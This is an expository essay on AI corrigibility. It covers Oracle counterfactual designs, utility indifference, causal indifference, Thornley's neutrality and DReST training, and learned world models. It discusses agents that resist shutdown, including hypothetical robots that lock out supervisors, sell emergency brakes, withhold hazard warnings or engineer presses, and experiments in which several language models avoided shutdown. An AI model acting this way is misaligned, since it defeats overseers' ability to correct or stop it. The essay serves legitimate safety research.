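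To see why this might be useful, suppose a town asks an Oracle whether its bank will fail this month. If the Oracle says yes, people will withdraw their money and the bank will fail, but if it says no, they will leave their money in and the bank will survive. Either answer will be correct once people have read it, so a reward for accuracy gives the Oracle no reason to choose the one that saves the bank. The Oracle may even have a reason to make the bank fail, if a closed bank is easier to predict. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that an Oracle that takes account of its own influence can have an incentive to make the world more predictable.

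If nobody reads the answer, whether the bank survives depends on its finances. Nothing the Oracle writes can change that, so it no longer has to find a forecast that will come true because people believe it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a diagram in which the actual world, where people read the answer, has no effect on the Oracle's reward.

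This works only if an answer that people read can't earn the Oracle any reward later. In the discussion of *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's announcement of the design, a commenter imagines an Oracle that repeats one manipulative message until somebody reads it and gives the Oracle the highest possible reward. Armstrong replies that each answer has its own reward, and that the Oracle's part is over before anyone reads the answer. The designers choose the reward, so they can impose this condition, and they have to, because otherwise the Oracle would not ignore the worlds where people read the answer.

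### When reading the answer changes the outcome

Suppose a town asks an Oracle how many people will drown in this week's flood. If the town hears nothing or a number below 50, everyone will stay home and 200 people will drown. If it hears 50 or more, it will evacuate and only 3 will drown. Any published forecast will therefore be wrong. An Oracle that forecasts as if nobody will read its answer will predict 200 deaths, the town will evacuate, and the forecast will be off by 197.

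This is the warning the town needed. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, observes that when we ask about future risks, we want predictions that defeat themselves. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, considers how likely an influential market forecaster's predictions are to do this. But a hospital that used the figure of 200 to decide how many staff to call in would be badly misled, because the Oracle predicted what would have happened if the town had not asked. Someone still has to work out what will happen now that it has. The Oracle's forecast is useless for some questions, such as how many people will change their minds after reading the answer.

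A reader of *An Oracle standard trick* points out that the forecasts should get worse as people come to depend on them. If every company used the Oracle to make decisions, a missing answer would be a shock. The Oracle's forecast for the stock market would then describe how the market behaves when traders have suddenly lost their best source of information, which may be very different from how it behaves on a normal day.

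People might also react to an erased answer by asking a second Oracle the same question, which Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against. In the flood example, the second Oracle would say 200 and the town would evacuate, so only 3 people would drown. The first Oracle can foresee this, and it is rewarded only when its own answer is erased, so it does best to say 3. On an ordinary day the town would read that answer and stay at home, and 200 people would drown.

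Someone in the discussion of *Oracle paper* suggests having the Oracle assume that all its future answers will be erased too, which would make it safe to ask again. Armstrong replies that a very odd world could then determine every answer. If each answer has a one in a hundred chance of being erased, ten in a row will be erased with probability one in 10²⁰, and by then the person asking would probably be behaving very strangely out of frustration. He would rather make erasures rarer and forbid people to ask again. This is the earlier problem of strange worlds, except that the strangeness comes from a frustrated person instead of a demon.

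Even if only one flood warning in a hundred is erased, and nobody may ask again, the town will face one flood in a hundred without a warning. Holtman avoids this by having the Oracle only imagine the erasures. His Oracle shows people every answer, but chooses it by working out which answer would be most accurate in an imagined world where they always see a blank screen. It has to predict how people would respond to a blank screen without ever having seen them do so. Holtman suggests that it could learn from times when people read the answer to an unrelated question, which would have told them as little about the present question as a blank screen would. The problem with a second Oracle remains if people in the imagined world would consult one.

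Real erasures give the Oracle examples of the situation it has to predict, but it may still learn the wrong rule from them. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that if none of a system's training examples include a forecast that affected the outcome, we can't tell from them what it will do when its forecasts do have an effect. It might predict what would happen without its answer, or what will happen once people have read it. Both rules give the same forecast whenever the answer is erased, so they earn the same reward. In the town with the shaky bank, an Oracle following the first rule would report on the bank's finances, while one following the second might predict a run on the bank and thereby start one.

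## Agents that disregard the chance of being shut down

People who build an artificial agent may want to switch it off, and a capable agent can affect whether they do. As with the coin, a constant reward in the worlds where they switch it off would give the agent a reason to interfere unless the constant was exactly right. The designer could instead convince the agent that nobody can shut it down, but Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, object that this false belief might lead to other false beliefs that make the agent less capable.

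### A payment that keeps up with the agent's plans

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed a correction to the agent's utility that needs no false belief. He imagined a person holding a detonator, ready to destroy an artificial agent if it turned against people. A clever agent would take control of the detonator before rebelling. But if it didn't mind being blown up, Armstrong reasoned, it would probably leave the detonator alone, because a plan with fewer steps is less likely to fail. A designer could make the agent indifferent by making destruction worth as much to it as a successful rebellion, but would have to know how much it valued a rebellion. Armstrong's correction uses the agent's own expectations instead.

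Suppose the event is that a supervisor presses a shutdown button. In worlds where she doesn't press it, the agent keeps its original utility, u. In worlds where she does, its utility becomes

v = u − E(u | press) + E(u | no press).

E(u | press) is the utility the agent expects if she presses, and E(u | no press) is what it expects if she doesn't. Both averages cover only worlds with the same history up to that moment, including the agent's own actions. The correction therefore changes whenever the agent's plans change.

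For example, a robot that prints books does work worth 4 in the morning and 6 in the afternoon. At midday, its supervisor presses the shutdown button with probability 0.4. In the morning, the robot can spend 1 on locking her out of the room or on annoying her until she is likely to press it. The robot can also spend 3 on extra paper, which will earn it 4 if it is still working in the afternoon.

| What the robot does in the morning | Probability that she presses | Utility if she presses | Utility if she doesn't | Expected utility without the correction | Expected utility with it |
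|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works as usual | 0.4 | 4 | 10 | 7.6 | 10 |
| Locks her out | 0.01 | 3 | 9 | 8.94 | 9 |
| Annoys her | 0.9 | 3 | 9 | 3.6 | 9 |
| Buys extra paper | 0.4 | 1 | 11 | 7 | 11 |

Without the correction, the robot locks her out. With it, the robot gets a compensation payment in the worlds where she presses, which is 6 on the first three lines and 10 on the last. This brings its utility there up to what it expects if she doesn't press. Its expected utility is then

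P(press) × E(u | no press) + P(no press) × E(u | no press) = E(u | no press).

The probability of a press no longer appears in the formula, so the robot gains nothing by changing that probability. In the coin example, the designer would have to reset c whenever the agent's prospects on tails changed, but this formula makes the adjustment automatically.

The last line of the table shows the side effect: the corrected robot believes that the chance of a press is 0.4, but it plans and bets as if the chance were zero. An ordinary robot that couldn't influence the supervisor would buy the paper only if it thought the probability of a press was below one quarter. The corrected robot buys it at any probability short of 1, because it ranks its plans by what they will bring if she doesn't press. It will also accept a bet that wins it 1 if she doesn't press and loses it 1,000 if she does, because accepting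 raises the compensation from 6 to 1,007, which covers the whole loss.

Armstrong preferred to attach the correction to something like a quantum measurement, which would then set off the explosives with high probability. He wanted the probability to be constant and the agent to be unable to rule out either result in advance. If the agent became certain of a press, working out what to expect without one would mean dividing zero by zero. He thought an agent able to rewrite itself would probably keep the correction, but warned that this was not guaranteed.

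### A second utility for shutting down

Armstrong's correction makes the agent indifferent to the press, but it doesn't tell the agent to stop working afterwards. Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong took up the idea in *Corrigibility* (2015), a paper about agents that tolerate or assist people's attempts to correct them. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, restate their version with two utilities, one for the agent's normal work and one for shutting down. If the supervisor presses, the agent gets its shutdown utility plus a compensation payment

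f = E(normal utility | no press) − E(shutdown utility | press).

Let the robot's shutdown utility be 0 if all the machinery stops and −100 if any of it keeps running. If the robot works as usual in the morning and can stop everything, f is 10 − 0 = 10. The calculation of f assumes the robot will do its best to shut down, and f is fixed once the supervisor presses the button. Stopping is then worth 0 + 10 = 10 and carrying on is worth −100 + 10 = −90, so the robot stops. Unlike the coin bettor with a fixed reward, who had no reason to do anything in particular after heads, this robot has a reason to obey.

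Before midday, though, the payment removes any reason for the robot to prepare to obey. Suppose the presses have an emergency brake that the robot needs only for a shutdown and can sell for 0.5. If it sells the brake and the supervisor then presses the button, the machinery will keep running and the shutdown utility will be −100. But the payment f will rise to 110.5, so the robot sells the brake because it expects 10.5 whether or not she presses the button.

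The robot won't spend time or materials mending a worn cable between the button and the machinery either. It might also build a helper in the morning that will go on printing after the robot has stopped. The robot will leave out an off-switch for the helper if adding one takes any resources. Carey and Everitt list these among the faults that Soares and colleagues found. Agents with this utility need not preserve equipment that only a shutdown requires, make sure they receive the right instruction, or avoid creating other agents that can't be corrected.

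The words "if she doesn't press" cause another fault, because the agent can affect what the absence of a press is evidence of. Suppose there is a one in a hundred chance that a publisher will place an order before midday, worth an extra 100 to the robot if it works in the afternoon. If the robot does nothing unusual, the order is independent of the button, so the robot expects 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 11 if the supervisor doesn't press. Now suppose the robot can arrange for her to receive a complaint that will make her press unless the order has arrived. She will then refrain from pressing only if there is an order, so the robot expects 10 + 100 = 110 if she doesn't press.

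The robot would give up almost 99 to make this arrangement, even though it raises the probability of a press from 0.4 to 0.99 and cuts the robot's expected output from 8.2 to about 5.1. An agent that only believed the supervisor would never press would have no reason to do this, unless it also believed that a complaint could bring in orders. The bettor that moved its fixed reward from one side of the coin to the other showed the same kind of magical thinking.

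### Setting the button by hand

Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, deals with both faults by changing what the agent supposes about the press. The agent no longer asks what it should expect on learning that the supervisor has or hasn't pressed. It imagines that someone outside the story sets her decision by hand and leaves everything else as it was. Researchers on causation call this an intervention and write it with the word "do". As Carey and Everitt present the method, the agent maximises

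E(normal utility | do(no press)) + E(shutdown utility | do(press)).

The robot now has no reason to pay for the arrangement with the complaint, because the first term is 11 with or without it. If someone sets the supervisor's decision to "no press" by hand, the probability of the order is still 0.01. Keeping the brake is worth 10 + 0 = 10 and selling it is worth 10.5 − 100 = −89.5, so the robot keeps it. For the same reason, the robot will mend the cable and fit the helper with an off-switch.

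The robot no longer ignores the worlds where the supervisor presses the button. It gives them a fixed weight, whether it thinks the chance of a press is one in two or one in a million, and it cannot change that weight by locking her out. It still buys the extra paper, because its shutdown utility depends only on whether the machinery stops, not on the money wasted.

Carey and Everitt prove what the two methods can guarantee in a model where the agent acts, a person may ask it to shut down, and the agent acts again. Their standard, "shutdown instructability", has three conditions. The agent must shut down whenever the person asks. It must ensure that she is vigilant, meaning that she asks whenever letting it continue has a worse expected outcome for her than stopping it. And stopping it must not leave her worse off on average, since an agent could otherwise make itself indispensable, for example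 by taking over a hospital's power supply. An agent that meets all three conditions has an expected value to her of at least zero.

They show that utility indifference achieves a weaker version of this standard, in which the agent obeys the requests that actually occur. Their proof assumes that every instruction has some chance of being given, and that the agent will still be able to obey whatever it did earlier in its normal work. The robot that sold its brake violates the second assumption. Causal indifference requires only that some obedient policy exists and that the penalty for failing to shut down is large enough. It then achieves the full standard, which covers requests that would never arise in practice.

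Both proofs make the strong assumption that an indifferent agent will leave the person vigilant. Suppose the robot notices that its ink gives off poisonous fumes, and that warning the supervisor would lose it 0.1 through delay. The warning could affect only whether she presses the button, which the robot's formula already fixes, so the robot keeps quiet and saves the time. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that causal indifference gives an agent no incentive to inform people properly. They offer a method that strictly requires vigilance, but they define vigilance in terms of what is really good for the person. As they admit, a designer who could specify that might instead build an agent that maximised it.

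### No preference between a short run and a long one

Elliott Thornley proved that, under certain assumptions, agents will usually want either to prevent or to cause the pressing of their off-button. He tried to avoid this result by dropping the assumption that agents have complete preferences. If an agent with complete preferences is exactly indifferent between a short run and a long one, even a tiny improvement to the long run will make it prefer the long run, and it may then resist shutdown.

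In work published in 2024 and 2025, Thornley proposed training agents to have preferences only between runs that last the same time before shutdown. The robot would prefer a morning's work worth 4 to one worth 3, and a full day worth 11 to one worth 10. But it would have no preference between any morning and any full day, however good or bad they were. No single utility scale can describe these preferences, because a full day would need the same utility as both mornings, and the robot prefers one morning to the other.

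Such preferences are common in people. Someone who can't choose between a piano and a holiday usually still can't choose if the seller takes £5 off the piano. Thornley defines "preference" by behaviour alone. An agent prefers one option to another if it would reliably choose the first, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

Thornley argues that a robot with no preference about how long it runs before shutdown need not resist shutdown at random, because a capable agent in the real world never chooses directly between a short run and a long one. It can't be certain when people will shut it down, so each of its options leaves some chance of every length. To predict what the agent will do, Thornley adds the condition that an agent with no preference between two things won't give up anything to make one of them more likely, just as a traveller who doesn't care which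 of two hotels he stays in won't bribe the booking clerk.

Together with some technical conditions, this implies what Thornley calls neutrality. A neutral agent chooses one act over another if the first is at least as good for every length of run and better for some length, whatever the probabilities of the lengths. Our robot gets 3 in a short run and 9 in a long one if it locks out the supervisor, and 4 and 10 if it works as usual. It therefore doesn't lock her out, even though doing so would make a long run far more likely.

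Neutrality doesn't settle whether the robot should buy the paper, which makes a short run worse and a long run better. For this, Thornley needs a way to compare gains across lengths, and he borrows one from Ramsey. The designer trains the robot to be indifferent between certain pairs of fifty-fifty gambles, so that losing 1 in a short run exactly balances gaining 1 in a long one. Then the argument can go in three steps:

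1. Working as usual brings 4 or 10. The robot prefers this to a fifty-fifty gamble between a short run worth 3.5 and a long run worth 9.5, because the gamble is worse at both lengths.
2. It is indifferent between that gamble and a fifty-fifty gamble between 1.5 and 11.5, which moves 2 from the short run to the long one.
3. It prefers the gamble between 1.5 and 11.5 to buying the paper, which brings 1 or 11, because the gamble is better at both lengths.

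If its preferences are transitive, the robot prefers working as usual to buying the paper. The argument never uses the actual probability of a press. In general, the agent chooses act X over act Y whenever

sum of u(X | l) over all lengths l > sum of u(Y | l) over all lengths l,

where u(X | l) is the utility it expects from X in a run of length l. Thornley calls this condition Neutrality+. It is the formula for expected utility with the probabilities of the lengths taken out. Working as usual scores 4 + 10 = 14 and buying the paper scores 1 + 11 = 12.

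### Weights from the designer

An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ doesn't ignore any worlds, unlike the bettor with a fixed reward or the robot with Armstrong's correction. When a robot that satisfies Neutrality+ decides whether to buy the paper, it counts the cost of the paper in a short run against buying it. But its training determines how much weight it gives that cost, regardless of how likely it thinks a short run is.

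If the designer instead makes a gain of 1 in a long run balance a loss of 9 in a short one, working as usual scores 4 + 9 × 10 = 94 and buying the paper scores 1 + 9 × 11 = 100. The robot then buys the paper, as an ordinary robot would if it gave a press a probability of 0.1 and could do nothing about it. An observer who tried to infer the robot's belief from its purchases would get a number that the designer had chosen. The robot could believe that the probability was 0.4 or 0.9, and say so if asked. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) compares such agents to a person who is certain that nothing can change the probability of dying at each moment. That person might still save for old age, but wouldn't pay for a safer car.

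The robot's other beliefs still matter, because it needs them to work out what to expect from a run of each length. As a result, the trick with the publisher's order works again. If the robot arranges for the supervisor to press unless the order arrives, a long run is worth 110, and the arrangement scores 4 + 110 = 114, compared with 4 + 11 = 15 for doing nothing unusual. So the robot would make the arrangement, even though this would almost certainly get it shut down.

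Thornley discusses a related case, in which an agent takes having resisted and survived as evidence of its own power, and so expects more from a long run. He replies that surviving after very little effort would be even stronger evidence, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting and would probably fail. This is a fair answer for that case, but it doesn't help with the order, because the arrangement is valuable to the robot even if it takes almost no effort.

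Neutrality also only stops an agent from resisting shutdown when resisting uses up resources. Thornley thinks it nearly always does, because it takes time and energy that the agent could spend on something else. An agent might still build a factory on top of its off-switch because that was the best site, so he suggests having several switches. And since a neutral agent never uses resources to raise or lower the probability of a shutdown, our robot still won't spend anything on mending the cable.

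### Training with coins

Thornley and colleagues train these preferences with a reward called DReST ("Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories"). They tested it on simple agents that move around a small grid and collect coins. In one grid, a run lasts four steps, but the agent can extend it to eight by entering a square with a "shutdown-delay button". The best the agent can get is a coin worth 2 in a short run and a coin worth 3 in a long one.

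The agent plays the same grid many times, and for each coin of value c its reward is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here i is the number of the current run, a is how many times the agent has already chosen a run of this length, k is the number of possible lengths, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by m, the most that the agent could collect in a run of this length, makes the best short run and the best long run equally rewarding. The first factor penalises repetition. If λ is 0.9 and there are two lengths, the second run earns about 5 per cent less than the basic reward if it repeats the length of the first, and about 5 per cent more if it doesn't. If the first ten runs are all long, another long run would earn 59 per cent of the basic reward and a short one 169 per cent.

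The agent can't remember its earlier runs, so it can't alternate between pressing the delay button and leaving it alone. Thornley and colleagues prove that every policy that maximises this reward over more than one run presses the button at random exactly half the time, then collects as much as possible in whatever time it has.

Usefulness is the average share of coins the agent collects out of those available in a run of the length it chose. Neutrality is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of randomness, of its choice of length. If the agent chooses length l with probability p(l), its neutrality is minus the sum of p(l) × log₂ p(l). With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a 90–10 split scores about 0.47, and always choosing the same length scores 0. In these first experiments, the agents learned to be both useful and neutral, and they didn't need many more runs than agents with an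 ordinary reward to learn to collect coins.

But each of those agents trained in a single grid. Cullen and colleagues used two common training methods, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on 976 grids, then tested them on 200 unseen grids. They also fine-tuned a language model to read a description of a grid and choose among five plans, such as pressing the button and collecting the coin worth 4.

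| System tested | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained with PPO | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Neural network trained with A2C | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 1.0 | 0.96 |

An agent that chose one of two lengths 79 per cent of the time would score about 0.75 for neutrality. That may be good enough, because Thornley's argument requires only a random choice, not an even one. The two networks were also 11 and 18 per cent more useful than networks trained with an ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing randomly kept the two networks from overfitting to the training grids.

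None of these scores measures whether an agent would, as the theory predicts, refuse to give anything up to influence its own shutdown. *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a later summary of the work, describes a test of this kind on two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The test differed from the models' training.

| Model | Average probability of paying to influence shutdown, before and after DReST | Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice, before and after |
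|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.62 → 0.30 | 0.59 → 0.01 |
| Llama | 0.42 → 0.23 | 0.53 → 0.00 |

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* treats these figures as early evidence for the method, and they do move in the right direction. But a neutral agent should never pay, so the average probability should be close to zero. The models may have learned to choose at random and kept doing so in a test where, according to Thornley's theory, they should choose firmly. He expects capable agents to stop randomising once real costs are involved, and these two small models had only partly done so.

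### Whether the cure is needed, and what it costs

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, David Thorstad questions whether agents need such unusual preferences. Thornley's theorem concerns what an agent wants when nobody has asked it to shut down. Thorstad's dog would like to eat something disgusting it has found in the street, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an urgent request to shut down would give an artificial agent reason to think that continuing might be disastrous. An agent with any respect for human wishes would also care whether it obeyed or defied the request, but the theorem assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it tampers with the button, except for the consequences.

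Thornley's proposal is meant for cases where training has failed to produce that respect. He calls it a third line of defence, after making agents want what we want and making them dislike resisting shutdown. He argues that the first two depend on complicated human preferences, whereas choosing at random between lengths is simple enough to train reliably. Thorstad replies that an agent could fall well short of always doing what we want and still care enough about us not to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. They disagree mainly about how badly training is likely to fail, which the theorem can't settle.

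Experiments on existing models also haven't settled whether the worry about shutdown is justified. Thorstad discusses a study by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen language models worked through mathematics problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. An instruction to comply with shutdown requests reduced the rate to 2 per cent or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that resistance disappeared in the three models they tested when the instructions explained exactly how to comply. Cullen and colleagues cite such experiments as initial support for the worry. Thorstad thinks they mostly suggest that people should give clear instructions.

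His other objection is that neutral agents give up too much. He compares them to someone who decides not to pay his taxes because he will be richer that way whether or not he goes to jail for tax evasion. This reasoning overlooks that paying affects whether he goes to jail. A neutral agent in a grid similarly ignores the extra coins it could collect in a longer run. Suppose a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers 1,000. An agent that always extends its run collects 1,000, while one trained with DReST averages 500.5. Both get a perfect score for usefulness, because the measure compares each run only with others of the same length.

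Cullen and colleagues chose that measure deliberately, because counting all the coins would reward agents for preferring long runs, the preference they want to remove. Thornley would add that a deployed agent wouldn't choose between the two lengths at random, and could still make investments that bring later benefits. The grid therefore exaggerates the loss, but some loss remains. A neutral agent won't make a small payment even when it would greatly improve the chance of finishing a valuable job before a shutdown.

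Thornley can limit this problem by defining a run's length as the time until the agent receives a particular shutdown signal. Being hit by a car then doesn't shorten a robot's run, so the robot can take as much care in traffic as any other robot.

Thornley also concedes that neutral agents can be reckless. Suppose our robot can print a pirated edition, which adds 1 to its morning's earnings but raises the probability that the supervisor will press the button from 0.4 to 0.9. With equal weights, printing the pirated edition scores 5 + 11 = 16 against 14 for honest work, so the robot prints it. Armstrong's correction and causal indifference would lead it to do the same. Thornley answers that the robot will at least let the supervisor shut it down, and that its designers can then retrain it to dislike piracy, though it may have sold the books by then.

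## Agents that learn their own world model

The printing robot knew how likely its supervisor was to press the button and what each of its plans would earn. Like the coin bettor, it had a correct world model and a separate reward that a designer could change without changing the model. A world model is the part of an agent that predicts the results of its actions. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to learn this model from experience. If what it learns depends on its reward, a designer who sets a fixed reward in some worlds may also change what the agent knows about them.

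MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learns a model of this kind. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes the model's three parts. The first turns what the program has seen, such as a Go board, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The third predicts from any hidden state how much reward will follow and which move the program will choose. MuZero uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves before picking a move.

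Training compares MuZero's predictions for the next five moves with the rewards it received, the results that followed and the moves its search rated best. It never compares the hidden state with the real board or screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues left this out because a model that has to reproduce every pixel uses most of its capacity on details that may not matter for play. MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, although only AlphaZero had been given the rules. It also set a record for average performance on 57 Atari games.

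### When two models count as the same

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out the theory behind such models. A planning agent keeps an estimate, v, of how much reward will follow from each state. To improve the estimate for a state s and an action a, it calculates

r(s, a) + γ × [sum of p(s′ | s, a) × v(s′) over the possible next states s′].

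Here r is the expected immediate reward, p is the probability of each next state, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of estimates v, if this calculation always gives the same result with either model. An agent that uses only those policies and estimates can't tell the two models apart.

Suppose the coin has landed heads, and the agent with the fixed reward can strike a match beside the table, which would burn the table with probability 0.9. Because the reward on heads is constant, a burnt table and an intact one are both worth 10 to the agent. If we leave out the discount, striking the match is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 10. A model that gives the fire a probability of 0.1 also yields 10, so training on values will never correct that probability.

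| Model's probability of a fire | Value of striking the match if both outcomes are worth 10 | Value if a burnt table is worth 0 | Error in predicting what happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (true) | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 (false) | 10 | 9 | 1.76 |

The mistake does the agent no harm until the designer changes the reward. Suppose the designer decides that a burnt table is worth 0 and an intact one is still worth 10, and somebody offers the agent 2 to strike the match. With the true model, the agent expects 3 from accepting and 10 from leaving the match alone, so it refuses. With the false model, which it learned by ignoring what happened after heads, it expects 11 from accepting, so it strikes the match and sets fire to the table.

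Armstrong and O'Rourke's effective disbelief requires an agent that still gives heads its true probability, but an agent that learns its own world model may not have a probability for heads. If the toss ends the game, the model needs only the expected rewards for accepting and refusing the bet, which are 0.5c + 0.5 and 0.5c. These figures already combine belief and value, like the 7.2 for taking the umbrella, and the model can store them without storing the probability of one half separately. MuZero, for example, predicts a single next hidden state for each move, so it does not represent heads and tails as separate outcomes. With the squared-error training that Schrittwieser and colleagues used for board games, it would learn only the average reward.

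More varied training would remove the ignorance. Once a burnt table is worth less than an intact one, the value of striking the match is 10 × (1 − p). The true value is 1, so p must be 0.9. Grimm and colleagues prove that, in general, the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as the designer adds policies and estimates, until only the true model is left. With finitely many states, this takes as many independent estimates as there are states, and policies that between them try every action in every state. An estimate that is the same in every state rules out no transition probabilities, because any set of probabilities adds up to 1.

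Designers accept that a model will leave some things out because this makes a small model more useful. Grimm and colleagues compared value-trained models with models fitted to the observed changes of state, using a four-room maze, a game of catch and the task of balancing a pole on a cart. The value-trained models generally led to better performance, especially when the models had little capacity. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) also counts it as an advantage that a model can ignore whatever is irrelevant to the task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this a "task-relevant misspecification", meaning that the model predicts value correctly even where it mispredicts what the agent will observe.

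### What MuZero's model gets right

In practice, MuZero's model isn't fully correct about value either. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the actual rewards. The errors were close to zero for very short sequences and grew with length, even when the actions followed the agent's own policy. They were larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. Models from early in training also made inaccurate predictions for the better policies the same agents learned later, except in Breakout, where the test may have covered too few steps to show this.

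When He and colleagues also removed the learned preference for familiar moves that normally guides MuZero's search, searching with the learned model worked to some extent in the cart game and failed completely in the other two. This preference therefore seems to keep the search in places where the model is reliable. The result may not hold for every game, since Schrittwieser and colleagues found that in Go, searching with MuZero's model worked as well as searching with a perfect one, even when searches ran a hundred times longer than in training.

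If the model is accurate mainly about what the agent tends to do, and the reward determines what that is, an engineer can't expect to replace the reward and keep a reliable model. However, He and colleagues measured errors in predicted reward, in games without randomness. They didn't examine states where the reward was constant, so the ignorance about the burning table follows from MuZero's training target, not from their experiments.

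A model trained to predict observations would learn about the table. In the conventional method that Grimm and colleagues describe, the training error is a standard measure of the distance between the true probabilities and the model's, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the false model this is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.76,

and training would reduce it whatever a burnt table was worth. The designer could then change the reward and leave the model alone.

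The reward can still influence such a model indirectly, through the data. An agent that doesn't care what happens after heads has no reason to strike the match, and if it never does, it will never see how often the table burns. Grimm and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by collecting data with random actions. A small model also can't be accurate about everything. Grimm and colleagues prove that fitting observations can produce a model that gives wrong values even when a model of the same size could have given the right ones. Still, He and colleagues suggest that other training targets, such as reconstructing observations, might help a model generalise when data are scarce, though they didn't test this.

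### Betting on a lever

Richens, Abel and colleagues prove in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that an agent that can competently pursue enough goals must have learned how its environment works, and that an observer can recover this knowledge from the agent's choices.

Their environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in. It can get from any state to any other, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent has at least two actions and always responds in the same way to the same goal and history. A goal is a sequence of things to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth n is the number of steps in the longest one. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem then says that an observer can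 estimate any transition probability p with an error of at most

√[2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If a lever opens a door with probability 0.3, and an agent with δ = 0.1 is competent up to depth 101, the error is at most about 0.068. At a hundred times that depth, the bound falls to about 0.007. The bound is much looser, relative to the probability itself, for rare events. For a transition with a probability of one in a thousand, the error at depth 101 could be nearly 0.005, so the agent may know almost nothing about it.

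In the proof, the observer makes the agent bet by giving it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. The agent presses a red or a blue button and then pulls the lever ten times. If it pressed red, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and if it pressed blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Button the best agent presses |
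|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | Blue |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | Blue |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | Red |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | Red |

The agent switches to red when k reaches 3, so the observer estimates the probability at about 3 in 10. De Finetti varied the price of a ticket until a person no longer cared which side of the bet he took, and here the observer varies k for the same purpose. The agent doesn't have to be perfect, because any agent that always achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible chance must switch at the same point. Pressing red at k = 2 would give it at most 62 per cent of that chance, and pressing blue at k = 3 would give it at most 54 per cent.

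Pressing either button can achieve the goal, but an agent might care more about achieving it one way than the other. If success after pressing blue is worth five times as much to the agent, it will switch at k = 4, and the observer will put the probability at 0.4. The husband who valued money five times as much if his wife lived misled his observer in the same way. But this agent's preference visibly lowers its success rate. At k = 3, it succeeds only 35 per cent of the time when it could have succeeded 65 per cent of the time. An observer who knows what success rate is possible can watch repeated attempts and see that the agent doesn't meet the theorem's condition. The wife's operation happens only once, so nobody can check the husband's bets this way.

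Richens and colleagues compare their method with two older ones. Planning derives behaviour from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from a world model and the agent's behaviour. Their own method infers the world model from the behaviour and the goal. Each method requires two of the three to be known, so theirs recovers an agent's beliefs only if its values are already known. The theorem about levers doesn't show how to infer both beliefs and values from choices.

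The paper also contrasts its theorem with Savage's, which can assign beliefs and utilities to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing. The paper's theorem recovers the true probabilities, because an agent that was wrong about them would fail at its goals. If we assume only that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own world model, we can use the same questions to find out what it believes, whether or not its beliefs are true.

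The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain all the information in a world model. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan, or stores it in a separate part that an engineer could replace.

### How many goals it takes

An agent that cares only about what happens immediately doesn't need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is perfect at every one-step goal, its choices put no limits on any single transition probability. If it chooses the lever over the handle, the lever may open the door 99 times in 100 or once in 100, as long as the handle works no better. They conclude that no procedure can even partly determine the probabilities. This is slightly overstated, since the choice shows that the lever is at least as likely to work as the handle, though a ranking of actions is much less than a world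 model.

To test their method, they randomly generated an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement in it. The observer's procedure saw only the agents' choices. Its average error in the transition probabilities was as follows:

| Greatest depth of the goals | Agents trained on 500 steps | Agents trained on 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
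| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals helped much more with the well-trained agents, because the observer soon reached the limit of what the other agents knew. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked reasonably well on average.

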